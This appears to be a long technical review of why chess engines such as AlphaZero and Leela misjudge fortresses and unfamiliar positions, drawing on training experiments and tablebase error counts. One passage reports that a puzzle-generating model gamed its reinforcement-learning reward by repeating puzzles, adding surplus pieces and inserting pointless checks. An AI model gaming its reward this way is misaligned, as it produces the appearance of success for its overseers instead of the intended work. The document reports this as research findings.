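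In a set of 15 puzzles, each one changes the success rate by 6.7 percentage points. Some published success rates don't match the puzzle counts in the appendix: 11.76% is two out of 17, not out of 15, and 3.64% on the Penrose set is two out of 55. The sets may have changed slightly between experiments.

Many of the puzzles come from Steingrimsson's work on fortresses and Copeland's *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* (2021). They include Rudolph's wall of pawns and the 1947 study by Vitaly Chekhover that Crystal 5 failed to solve in twelve hours. The position in which Hazai offered his queen is in both sets, but engines are scored on their evaluation of it in one and on their moves in the other.

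In a game by a player named Hasek, each side has a rook and seven pawns:

`r7/7k/5R2/p3p3/Pp1pPp2/1PpP1Pp1/K1P3P1/8 w - - 0 1`

All the pawns face each other in pairs, and Black's rook can enter White's position only along the h-file. White gives up the rook, which looks senseless when material is level. The Penrose set includes a position with the same pawns in which White's king has reached e2 and the white rook is gone. If Black's rook now goes to h1, it controls the whole first rank, while black pawns guard the other squares next to the king. White has no legal move and isn't in check, so the game is a draw by stalemate. If White still had the rook, it could probably move, which would prevent the stalemate. To evaluate the sacrifice correctly, an engine has to account for White saving the game by running out of legal moves.

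Alexey Troitsky's study of 1916 gives White five bishops against a single pawn:

`1B3B1B/2B5/p6B/8/8/8/8/1k1K4 w - - 0 1`

All five bishops move on dark squares, so they can't mate on their own, for the same reason that Black's three can't in Penrose's position. A black king in the corner on a1 can escape to a2 or b1, which are light squares. White's king can guard b1 from c1 or c2, but only Black's own pawn can block a2. White uses zugzwang to force the pawn from a6 to a2, then mates along the diagonal from h8 to a1. An engine that only counted material would correctly score this position as a win, but it could still play without a plan until the fifty-move rule ended the game. A puzzle like this therefore has to be scored by the moves the engine plays.

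Tim Krabbé's collection of underpromotions, pawns that become something less than a queen, supplied another puzzle:

`4b1k1/P4pPp/1R3P1P/2r5/8/1P6/1K6/8 w - - 0 1`

The appendix lists the position as Sokolsky against Ravinsky, USSR 1938, though Copeland calls the game ill-sourced. White's a-pawn is about to promote. Black's king and pawns can't move, so Black can move only a rook and a bishop. A new queen or rook on a8 would pin the bishop on e8 to the king, leaving Black with only rook moves. Black would then offer the rook with check on c2, and taking it would be stalemate. White wins by promoting to a bishop, which can't pin along the rank.

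### Puzzles from a generator

People composed or collected all these puzzles one at a time. In 2025 Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, a group that included several members of Zahavy's team, trained a program to produce new ones. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* describes the program, a transformer with about 200 million parameters that writes a position as a FEN string, one symbol at a time. The group first trained it on 4.4 million puzzles from the chess site Lichess, then improved it by reinforcement learning, rewarding positions that passed two tests.

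The first test requires a single solution. At each step the best move must give a winning chance at least 0.5 higher than the second-best, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second test measures how counter-intuitive the solution is by comparing shallow and deep searches. If $V_t$ is the engine's score after a search to depth $t$ and $V_T$ its score at the greatest depth, the critical point is

$$v_{cp} = \min\{t : |V_T - V_t| \le \epsilon\}$$

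where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Suppose an engine scores a position at −5 until depth 17 and at +6 from depth 18. The critical point is then 18, and a puzzle with a higher critical point counts as more counter-intuitive.

Feng and colleagues chose the exact formula by trying different combinations of search statistics on 84 examples that people had labelled as counter-intuitive or not. Most of the weight, 0.8, went to Stockfish's critical point, and 0.1 went to a term that lowers the score when the solution captures material, since captures are easy to think of. On 41 further examples, the formula had an average precision of 0.74. Ranking every counter-intuitive puzzle above all the others would score 1, and a random order would score roughly 0.5. The formula therefore follows human judgement to some extent but far from exactly, and 41 examples is a small sample.

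During reinforcement learning, the generator received a reward of 1 for a position that passed both tests, 0 for any other legal position and −2 for an illegal one. It soon learned to exploit this scheme by repeating the same successful puzzle, adding surplus queens and knights, or giving the defender pointless checks that made the engine search deeper before it found the answer. Feng and colleagues reduced the problem, but did not eliminate it, by rewarding only puzzles that differed enough from earlier ones, limiting the number of pieces of each kind and penalising the model for drifting too far from its Lichess-trained version.

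The share of generated positions that passed both tests rose from 0.22% to 2.5%. The best generator trained on Lichess puzzles alone reached 0.4%. The share among Lichess puzzles is 2.1%, even though Lichess had already selected them for having a single solution. One of the new puzzles begins with a rook check that lets Black capture either of White's rooks. After Black's king takes one, White quietly retreats the queen to a1. Black takes the other rook, and White's queen and bishop are enough to win.

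Eight strong players rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3. For counter-intuitiveness, Lichess puzzles averaged 1.70, puzzles the program selected automatically averaged 1.98, and compositions from books averaged 2.05. A booklet of generated puzzles that experienced players had helped to select averaged 2.12. The booklet's lead over the book compositions is smaller than the spread of about 0.2 in the ratings, so it shows at most that the best generated puzzles are comparable with published ones.

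The method rewards a puzzle only if a deep search can solve it, so it is unlikely to produce a position like Penrose's. In Corbit's first log, the score stays within 1.2 pawns of its final value from depth 9 onwards, so the position would hardly count as counter-intuitive by this measure. It would also fail the other test, because White has four equally good moves.

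## Training an engine on the positions it never met

The most likely reason an AlphaZero-style engine misjudges Penrose's positions is that it has never played anything like them. All its training positions come from its own games, which become less varied as it improves. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tracked the network's first-move preferences during training. At the start it gave every legal move equal weight, and over time it came to favour a few. In human chess, by contrast, the earliest recorded players overwhelmingly opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and the range of accepted openings widened over the following centuries.

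Zahavy and colleagues explain why the narrowing is hard to avoid. An engine explores until it is fairly sure of the best moves, then reaches weak positions less and less often. It also tends to play the same move each time a position recurs, so it rarely plays out equally good alternatives. This hardly matters for winning from the usual starting position, but people also ask engines to analyse games full of mistakes. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, add that AlphaZero picks moves at random only early in the game, which limits how much it explores later. Locked boards usually arise in this later, less explored part of the game.

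Penrose's 2017 position is especially unlikely to arise in self-play. Black has three dark-squared bishops but started with one, so the other two must be promoted pawns, even though promoting to a queen would nearly always have been better. Black's queen and both rooks must also have ended up walled in behind their own pawns. If reaching the position took ten unusual choices, each with a 1% chance, self-play would need about $10^{20}$ games to get there once. Similar positions are rare in human games too. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, searched 528 million positions from Lichess games for boards where a side had two bishops on the same colour or more pieces of some kind than it starts with. Fewer than one in 200 qualified, and many of those presumably just had a second queen.

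The fortresses that come from real games are less exotic, so missing experience may explain less of the trouble there.

### Starting games from the puzzles

If lack of experience causes the problem, supplying that experience should fix it. Zahavy and colleagues tried this by training AlphaZero as usual, except that half its games began from puzzle positions. The engine wasn't given the solutions and had to learn from the results of its own games. They used a scaled-down version that was considerably weaker than the full AlphaZero but took less than a day to train. In the tests, it ran a million simulations per position.

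| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Half the games from puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Intermediate positions added | 88.23% | 96.23% |
| More random choice of moves added | 94.11% | 96.23% |
| Varied half-move clocks added | 94.11% | 100% |

Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

Trial and error could work on a locked board. In its early games from the 2017 position, AlphaZero will try both the pawn moves, which lose, and the king moves, which draw. If White moves only the king, the game lasts until the fifty-move rule ends it and provides up to 100 training positions with a target of exactly 0. Such positions are too rare in ordinary training to affect the weights much, but they can occur in a large share of the games that start from the 2017 position.

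After this training, the network evaluated the 2017 position correctly even without search. Its raw values showed a draw after the king moves and a loss after the pawn moves, while the ordinary AlphaZero had given all the moves about the same prior. So the training did more than push every evaluation towards a draw. The overall score also supports this, since calling all 53 Penrose positions draws would get 46 right. AlphaZero got 51, so it must have been right about at least five of the seven wins and losses.

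These scores, however, come from the training positions themselves, so an engine could do equally well by memorising 53 results. They do show that the network can represent the right evaluations and that self-play can find them when games start from the right positions.

The engine needed more help with the Challenge set because it has to find a whole sequence of moves. A game that starts from such a puzzle is only useful if the engine plays the solution. If the solution has four moves and the engine tries each with a probability of 5%, about one game in 160,000 follows it to the end. Starting some games from intermediate positions shortens the sequence. Once the network has learned the value of a position near the end, a search from a few moves earlier can find that position, and the network gradually learns the values of earlier positions, back to the start of the puzzle. With this training,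 the engine solved two more puzzles.

Training on intermediate positions probably also revealed part of the solution, since those positions presumably lie on the solution line. In Rudolph's problem, for example, the hard part is seeing that a wall of pawns is worth two bishops. An engine that has played games from the finished wall has already learned that the wall holds. The 76.47% is therefore the better measure of what AlphaZero learned without hints.

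In the next change, AlphaZero chose its training moves at random, favoring those visited more often. This solved one more puzzle and left one unsolved. Varying the half-move clock fixed the last two positions in the Penrose set, probably because a clock of 90 puts the draw only ten single moves away, within reach of the search. The network can learn the draw there first and then at lower clock values.

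Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the puzzles are hard both because they are unfamiliar and because AlphaZero doesn't explore enough. Unfamiliarity seems to matter more, since the new starting positions alone accounted for 11 of the 14 additional Challenge puzzles that AlphaZero solved.

### Two starting scores for the same engine

How much the training helped depends on how well AlphaZero did before it, and the paper's figures for that are inconsistent. The smaller discrepancy is in the number of puzzles. The 11.76% and the later Challenge scores all fit a set of 17 puzzles instead of the published 15 (the later scores match 13, 15 and 16 solved), so the comparison within the table at least seems to use the same puzzles throughout. The later Penrose scores fit the published 53 positions, but the first one doesn't.

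A bigger problem is that a chart elsewhere in the paper gives AlphaZero 40.88% on the Penrose set and 28.89% on the Challenge set, with the same stated configuration and the same million simulations. These figures match averages over three runs on the published sets (65 correct out of 159 and 13 out of 45).

A couple of extra positions can't explain a drop from 41% to 4%. A stricter limit on the value error could lower the Penrose score, but it wouldn't explain why the Challenge score also differs, since that score depends on moves. The most likely cause, though this is only a guess, is ordinary variation between training runs, which can change many Penrose results at once because so many of the positions are nearly identical. Zahavy and colleagues give no explanation.

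If the higher starting scores are right, training from puzzles raised AlphaZero's score from 41% to 96% on the Penrose set and from 29% to 76% on the Challenge set, which is still a large effect. But a starting score of 41% would mean that ordinary self-play already teaches the engine something about locked boards, while the lower figure of 3.64% suggests it teaches almost nothing.

### What carried over to unseen positions

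Zahavy and colleagues also tested whether AlphaZero could apply what it had learned to new positions. They ran two tests on the Penrose set, each with 17 positions that the engine didn't train on. When they picked the 17 at random, AlphaZero evaluated 15 correctly (88.24%). When they set aside the 2017 position and all its variants, and trained AlphaZero on the other Penrose position and its variants, it evaluated two correctly (11.76%).

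A program that called every position a draw would do about as well on the random split, since 17 randomly chosen positions from this set include about 15 draws on average. The split also puts similar positions in both the training and test sets. If a test position belongs to a group of three with the same pawns, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set. The score is consistent with AlphaZero having learned why these boards are locked, or only that boards with these pawns tend to be drawn.

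A habit of expecting draws can't explain AlphaZero's failure on the 2017 family. Of those 17 positions, 15 are draws, so always expecting a draw would have scored 88.24% there too, but AlphaZero got at least 13 of the draws wrong. The board it had trained on has the same basic idea, with a knight and two bishops trapped instead of a queen and two rooks, and Black ahead by 12 points instead of 29. A person who understands one of these boards should have little trouble with the other.

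The 17 positions are all variations on a single board, so the result is closer to one failure than to 15 separate ones. The ordinary AlphaZero also has no score on the same 17, so we can't tell whether training on the other family helped slightly or not at all. Still, this is the only test here in which the engine needed the idea and had no near copies of the answer to learn from. The result is one reason to give engines wider experience, for example through a team of agents that play differently.

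### Other networks on unfamiliar boards

Chess960, or Fischer random chess, is a simpler source of unfamiliar positions because it only shuffles the pieces on the back rank before the game. This makes memorised openings useless but leaves the aim unchanged. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to play without search, using positions that Stockfish had evaluated. A small model with 9 million parameters reached a blitz rating of 2054 on Lichess, but only 1539 at Chess960. The ratings come from different pools of opponents, so the gap of about 500 points is approximate.

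Mészáros and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters on Stockfish's preferred moves. Before training, they removed all positions with extra pieces or two bishops on the same colour, so that they could test the network on kinds of positions they knew it had never seen.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, familiar kind | 100% | 70.5% |
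| Puzzles, removed kind | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions, familiar kind | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions, extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions, two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Bare king against many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network applied the rules of chess well to the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, making only four illegal moves. Each time, it moved a pinned piece that was shielding its king from check.

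The quality of the moves is harder to judge, because an ordinary position may have several equally good moves, so a different choice from Stockfish's isn't necessarily a mistake. The puzzles are the fairest comparison because each has only one good move, and on them the network lost less than three percentage points. The usual habits of attack and capture still work on a board made unfamiliar by an extra queen, but they fail in a fortress, where the extra material is useless. Unfamiliarity alone may therefore do little harm. The serious errors come when the habits from training also fail on an unfamiliar board.

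The Chess960 results show such a habit. On 959 shuffled starting positions, the network opened by moving a pawn to d4 or c4 72% of the time, compared with 28% for Stockfish. These are good first moves in standard chess, but the best opening depends on where the pieces stand. The network was also weaker after the opening. In matches against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it scored 61% in standard chess and 36% in Chess960, even though full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for each side in the Chess960 games.

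The network's Lichess ratings were nearly the same in both forms of the game, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also play worse in Chess960 because they too rely on familiar patterns. But the network played a different mix of opponents in each form, facing humans in 57% of its Chess960 games and only 14% of its fast standard games, and bots in the rest.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines the 270-million-parameter network from Ruoss's group using probes, simple classifiers that predict from a network's internal activity whether a position contains a given feature. A probe trained on standard positions recognised knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away) with 83.6% accuracy in standard chess and 72.4% in Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues take the drop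 as evidence that the network memorised patterns instead of learning concepts, but part of the drop could come from the probe, which was also trained only on standard positions. A probe trained on Chess960 alone did no better, at 72.5%, but it had only 240 positions to work with.

All of these transformers trained on positions from human games rather than self-play, and they still did worse on unfamiliar boards. The problem therefore isn't unique to AlphaZero's method, although self-play does determine which boards are missing from its training data.

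### Choosing better starting positions

Hand-picked puzzles can cover only the weaknesses that people already know about. Trudeau and Bowling's method, Go-Exploit, automatically archives positions from earlier games or searches and starts new games from them. These games are shorter, so the same amount of play gives the network more independent results to learn from. Trudeau and Bowling report that the network's value estimates generalise better.

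*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an engine that uses a similar mixture, starting roughly half its training games after a short random opening and the other half from archived positions. The engine also limits the length of its games and uses a final search to decide the result of any game that reaches the limit. This saves computation, but it could be harmful in a fortress. If the limit stops the game before the fifty-move rule does, the network trains on the engine's own wrong evaluation instead of on a draw.

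Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, start games from positions that the engine has misjudged. They measure the error by a quantity called regret:

$$R(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\left(V(s_i)-z\right)^2$$

Here $V(s_i)$ is the searched value of the move played in position $s_i$, $z$ is the result and $T$ marks the end of the game. Regret is roughly the average squared error from a position onwards. If the engine evaluates a fortress at 0.9 until shortly before the draw, the regret is close to 0.81, compared with 0.01 for a position that it evaluates at 0.9 and goes on to win. Fortresses should therefore rank near the top of the list of positions to replay.

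In small-board Go, Othello and Hex, the method was on average 77 Elo stronger than ordinary AlphaZero training and 89 Elo stronger than Go-Exploit. It also raised a strong Go network's win rate against the open-source program KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%, after the network had stopped benefiting from either of the other methods. Tsai and colleagues didn't test chess. The method can only return to positions that a game or a search has already reached, so it might help with fortresses that turn up occasionally in self-play, but probably not with Penrose's position with three dark-squared bishops.

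Go provides a much harder test of training on known weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo. This revealed that KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo's developer then started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings, and the original opponent stopped winning. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new opponents against the repaired versions. One that used larger rings won 56% of its games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They also put a KataGo network through nine rounds of attack and defence. A fresh opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the defence, still won 81% of its games against the resulting network at a shallower search of 512 positions.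 A transformer trained from scratch had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. Human players find the rings much alike and easy to handle. The Go opponents could be trained to exploit whatever the repair had missed, whereas AlphaZero faced only 17 positions fixed in advance and still failed on nearly all of them when they came from a new family.

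## The network alone and with search, measured on solved endgames

Zahavy and colleagues put the gap between AlphaZero's raw policy and the full engine at about 1,000 Elo, but the gap depends on how much search the engine gets. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* describes a tournament in which AlphaZero's raw policy was rated 1777 and the full engine, with 400 simulations per move, was rated 2470, a gap of 693 points. The gap for a convolutional Leela network was 566 points, from 2292 to 2858.

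*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* measures one small network at five budgets, in matches against Stockfish 13.

| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1658 | |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

The whole gap is 1,593 points, and the first 100 simulations account for half of it. The lower ratings are rough. At 100 simulations, for example, the rating was 2328 instead of 2456 when measured against a weaker Stockfish opponent.

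Picking the move with the best resulting value requires one evaluation per legal move but no search tree. AlphaZero reached 1992 Elo this way and Leela reached 2418, so the method still lacks much of the gain from search.

### The newest networks without search

In a pool of programs that all played without search, the transformer of Monroe and colleagues was rated 2374 with its raw policy and 2466 when it tried every move. The older convolutional network was rated 2096 and 2168. The transformer's lead may be smaller than these ratings suggest, because the earlier tournament rated a different convolutional Leela network at 2292 and 2418, on a scale fixed by the same reference program.

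Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained the transformer further on games it played against itself without search. It had originally been trained to imitate a search, on games played by an engine that searched, so its training data included few of the positions it reaches when playing without search. A penalty kept the new policy from dropping moves that the old one rated as promising. The best version gained 17 ± 8 Elo, though the true gain is probably a little smaller because this version was the best of many configurations. A version trained only on puzzles solved 96.8% of a large test set, up from 93.9%, but lost 258 Elo, so puzzle scores are an unreliable guide to how well a network plays.

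Claims that such networks play like grandmasters rest mostly on online games. The largest transformer in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* had a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, but 2299 against other programs. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that a Lichess bot using only a Leela policy had passed 2600 in blitz and rapid. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), the network Miłosz and colleagues started from beat a human rated above 2100 by five games to none. A player with a 55% chance of winning each game would win all five one time in 20. Miłosz and colleagues prefer the word "master" to "grandmaster", and note that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls.

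Full engines are rated far higher. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. Leela's rating is 1,070 points above 2374, which is close to Zahavy's 1,000 points, but the two ratings come from different lists, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

### Counting errors against a tablebase

We can find the positions a network gets wrong, which its rating doesn't show, by checking it against tablebases. These give the true result for endings with up to seven pieces, kings included. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela on three endings with three pieces and six with four. They excluded positions in which every legal move has the same result, leaving about 20.7 million.

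The engine played one move from each position. A move counted as an error if it turned a theoretical win into a draw or a loss, or a theoretical draw into a loss. A winning move didn't have to be the quickest, so an engine could fail to make progress in a won ending without making an error by this definition. Haque and colleagues don't say how often it would run into the fifty-move rule.

*On the Road to Perfection?* used two convolutional networks from the same training run. The weak one came from early in the run, after 60 updates from random play, and was rated 1717 in self-play. The strong one was rated 3062 and was the run's best up to May 2021. Haque's (2021) master's thesis of the same title gives the full counts, which the table converts to errors per 100,000 positions. Some of the published percentages contradict the counts.

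| Ending | Weak, no search | Weak, 400 simulations | Weak, 1,600 | Strong, no search | Strong, 400 | Strong, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v. bare king | 525 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook v. bare king | 279 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn v. bare king | 4,537 | 151 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v. queen | 8,546 | 620 | 216 | 150 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Queen v. rook | 8,932 | 237 | 98 | 254 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
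| Rook v. rook | 7,296 | 251 | 27 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn v. pawn | 10,034 | 882 | 403 | 441 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| Pawn v. queen | 10,411 | 1,087 | 434 | 142 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Pawn v. rook | 11,663 | 1,099 | 645 | 240 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| All four-piece endings | 9,993 | 833 | 388 | 231 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

Training cut the raw policy's errors in the four-piece endings by a factor of 43. Adding 400 simulations of search helped the strong network more, cutting its errors by a factor of 67, compared with 12 for the weak network. The strong network without search made fewer errors overall than the weak network with 1,600 simulations.

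These rates are very low, but the positions aren't all hard. In many of them, the side to move can simply capture a queen or rook.

### An error that search repairs

`8/K7/2k5/8/8/3Q4/8/7q b - - 0 1`

Black is to move and can check with the queen on a1 or g1. Only the check on g1 wins. After the check on a1, White blocks with the queen on a6, which also gives check. If the black king steps aside, White takes the queen on a1, so Black has to exchange queens, leaving only the two kings. After the check on g1, White can block only by giving up the queen. The white king has to move instead, and Black has a forced win.

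The strong network's policy gave the wrong check a slightly higher prior than the winning one, 0.107 against 0.097. Its value estimates distinguished the moves much better, at 0.007 after the drawing check and 0.348 after the winning one. Since the priors were almost equal, PUCT gave the two moves almost the same exploration bonus, and the choice depended on the difference in value. The search switched to the winning check after only a few simulations. In most of the errors in the study, search similarly corrected a wrong first choice.

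### A correct move that search gives up

`8/6p1/8/8/8/K7/3P4/1k6 w - - 0 1`

White wins by pushing the pawn two squares to d4. Both pawns then advance, and White promotes on the fifth move, just before Black. Queen against queen is often a draw, but here White is to move and the black king is badly placed. White checks on d3, and if the king goes to c1, White checks again on c3. If the king then returns to b1, the white queen mates on b2. If the king goes to d1 instead, the white queen checks from a1, and once the king leaves the first rank, White takes the black queen on g1.

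If White starts with the king move to b3 instead, Black's pawn promotes first and the game is a draw.

The policy slightly favored the correct move, the pawn push, with a prior of 0.356 against 0.348 for the king move. But searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations all chose the king move. Most positions after the pawn push have values close to 0, which is reasonable for a race in which both sides get a queen. The values in this line rise above 0.99 only after the check from a1, fifteen single moves from the start. Until the search reached that point, the average value of the pawn push stayed below that of the king move. The pawn push's average value jumped after about 2,200 simulations, and the engine played the move from 2,700 simulations onward.

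(The thesis gives the raw values after the two moves as 0.146 and 0.105, but its text and one of its diagrams disagree about which belongs to which. The explanation doesn't depend on this, because the averages come from the whole search.)

The search can need thousands of simulations to correct a mistake. In one position with queen and rook against queen, the policy chose a winning rook move, and the search chose the same move for its first 36 simulations. The search then chose moves that only draw until it had run 80,187 simulations. In a pawn against rook ending, both the policy and the search chose a king move that only draws. The network gave the resulting drawn position a value of 0.91, and the search took about 12,000 simulations to find a win.

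*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), an early AlphaZero paper, suggested that errors in the network's values would cancel out when the search averaged them over a large tree. The errors didn't cancel out in these positions because related positions shared the same error, as positions in a fortress do.

Such cases are rare in small endings. Haque lists 19 positions, out of more than 20 million with four pieces, in which the policy was right and all three searches were wrong. Seventeen of these are pawn against pawn, but they include seven pairs of mirror images, so only ten are distinct. The rate was much higher in the sample of queen and rook against queen, with 27 among 830,716 positions.

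### Which positions cause the errors

Haque and colleagues sorted the positions by what they call decision depth. In a won position, this is the number of single moves to mate with best play. In a drawn position, it is the length of the longest loss that a wrong move allows. The raw policy's error rate depended more on how many positions existed at each depth than on the depth itself. It was high at depths with few positions, even when mate was only a few moves away.

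In queen against rook, search with 400 simulations removed all the errors at shallow depths but left some at greater depths. A few shallow errors remained in both queen against queen and pawn against queen.

In queen against rook, the raw policy made errors in about 2% of drawn positions, compared with 0.15% of won positions. Only about 3.5% of the positions in this ending are draws, so a draw is an exception, as it is in a fortress. But in most of the other four-piece endings the engine did at least as well on draws as on wins, so drawn positions aren't generally harder for it.

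Haque and colleagues attribute the raw policy's errors to the network having seen fewer examples of the rare depths in training. That would fit the failures on Penrose's positions, but they didn't test it. They counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games, and self-play might reach some depths far more or less often than their share of the tablebase suggests. Positions at a rare depth could also be unusual in some other way that makes them hard. The thesis lists counting the training positions as future work.

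Haque and colleagues blame the value estimate for the errors that search introduces. After many visits the average value decides the move, so a value that is wrong throughout part of the tree can outweigh a correct prior. This explanation follows almost directly from how MCTS works, and the traces of individual searches are consistent with it. But Haque and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the values are across a whole tablebase, so we don't know how often the value is wrong when the policy is right. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) also gives an example in which AlphaZero's policy picks a winning move while its value predicts a loss.

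In the thesis, the strong network's error rate without search rose from 0.009% with three pieces to 0.23% with four and 1.86% with five. With 1,600 simulations, the rates were zero, 0.0004% and 0.028%. The five-piece figures come from a single ending, queen and rook against queen, which Haque chose partly because it contains hard positions. The higher rates with five pieces may therefore be due as much to that choice as to the extra piece.

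### Stockfish and Leela on the same endings

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared Stockfish 15.1 with Leela on 17 endings, using the same definition of an error. The sets of three- and four-piece positions were mostly complete, while the five-piece sets, all with two white pieces against a black pawn, were 1% samples. Stockfish has no policy network, so its "raw policy" presumably means a move chosen with its evaluation and almost no search.

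| Positions | Stockfish errors | Leela errors |
|---|---|---|
| Four pieces, won | 1.57% | 0.93% |
| Four pieces, drawn | 1.36% | 0.81% |
| Five pieces, won | 1.40% | 1.66% |
| Five pieces, drawn | 2.61% | 1.86% |

Overall, Leela did better with four pieces, and Stockfish did better in most of the five-piece endings. A single ending, bishop and knight against pawn, produced three quarters of Stockfish's errors in drawn five-piece positions. Without that ending, Stockfish would have a lower error rate than Leela in those positions too, at 0.89% against 1.26%.

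Sadmine and colleagues then let both engines search up to 400 nodes (positions in the search tree) on four groups of four-piece positions where Leela had made clearly fewer errors. Both engines made far fewer errors with search, and Leela still made fewer than the other engine, but by a smaller margin.

They also checked whether the engines missed chances to capture the last black pawn. In the queen and rook against pawn ending, the pawn was under attack in 87% of the won positions that Stockfish got wrong, but in only 57.5% of those it got right. By those figures, Stockfish erred in about 0.39% of the positions with an attacked pawn and 0.08% of the others. In most of the other endings, though, both engines erred less often when the pawn was under attack.

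The engine settings make the comparison less certain. Sadmine and colleagues set Stockfish to an Elo of 2850 to match Leela. If they used Stockfish's usual strength limit, some of its errors may have come from the limit, which sometimes makes it play a weaker move than the best one it found. They don't name the Leela network, which was clearly weaker in these endings than Haque's strong network. In rook against rook, it made 9,150 errors without search, compared with 252 for Haque's network on a similar number of positions. The choice of Leela network could therefore matter more than the difference between the two engines.

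### Later networks, and the missing fortresses

Both studies used networks that Leela has since replaced, and no tablebase test of its transformers seems to have been published. The closest later measurement uses forced mates, which also have exact answers. Miłosz and colleagues gave the transformer up to 20,000 puzzles for each mate length. To solve a puzzle, its raw policy had to preserve the forced mate at every step.

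| Mate in | Solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Longer mates give the network more chances to go wrong, but the first move also seems harder to find. If the position after the first move of a mate in five were as hard as an average mate in four, the network would find that first move only about 75% of the time. Further training raised the score on mates in four to about 81%. A missed mate may still leave a won position, so these failure rates aren't comparable with the tablebase errors.

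The tablebase results suggest that unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the engines' blind spots. Many of the tested positions would hardly ever occur in a sensible game, yet the strong network kept the right result in 99.8% of the four-piece positions without search. But with so few pieces, the usual lessons about material and promotion mostly still apply, which isn't the case in a fortress.

Neither study tested the smallest common fortress, the bishop and a-pawn against a bare king, because both chose four-piece endings with two pieces on each side. Fortresses with more than seven pieces cannot be tested this way, because complete tablebases stop at seven. Penrose's 2017 position, for example, has 17 pieces.

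Scoring only the moves would also hide the main problem. When the side with more material faces a fortress, usually every sensible move keeps the draw, so an engine can evaluate the position as easily won and never make an error. In Penrose's position, an engine playing White would pass the test by moving its king, even if it scored the position at −28. A tablebase test of fortresses would have to compare the engine's values with the true results. Haque leaves a closer study of the value estimate to future work, and neither study measured the estimate's accuracy across these endings.

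## When deeper search corrects the network and when it does not

Search fixed nearly all of the network's mistakes in the small endgames, but it did worse on locked positions. Zahavy and colleagues plotted the scaled-down AlphaZero's priors, raw values and values after search for both of Penrose's positions, using a million simulations.

In the second Penrose position, the one with a single free bishop, White has two legal moves, both king moves that draw. The policy rightly gives them roughly equal priors, but the raw value after either move is a win for White. The search corrects this to a draw.

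In the 2017 position, the raw value is again a win for White, but this time the searched value is a loss. The correct result is a draw, which all four king moves achieve. The difference may come from the number of free bishops. One bishop runs out of new squares much sooner than three do, so more of the search's lines can end in a repetition.

It's odd that the network gives White a win in both positions, because Black is far ahead in material. The charts may show the values from Black's side, since the network scores a position for the side to move, which is Black after White's move. If so, the "win" is Black's, as the material would suggest, and the search of the 2017 position repeated the network's mistake. But for the AlphaZero that trained on the puzzles, the raw values after White's losing pawn moves are described as a loss, which is correct from White's side and counts against this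 explanation. On either reading, the search corrected one position and got the other wrong.

### A good first choice that search marks as lost

The same charts cover a puzzle from the Challenge set:

`8/8/2p5/2k5/p1p1B3/PpP5/rP6/2NK4 w - - 0 1`

White's knight takes the rook on a2, and Black's b-pawn takes the knight and is one step from promoting. White must now play the king to c1. If Black makes a queen on a1, White's bishop drops back to b1 and shuts her in the corner. (With the king on c2 instead, the bishop couldn't get there.)

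AlphaZero's network did well on the first move. Its policy favoured taking the rook, and its raw value after the capture was a draw. For the other moves the raw value was a win, which is wrong, or at least has the same doubtful sign as before. After the search, all the moves looked equally lost, so the engine no longer had a reason to prefer the drawing one. Averaging replaced the accurate value after the capture with a losing one, presumably because the positions that followed, with a black pawn about to promote, had much worse values.

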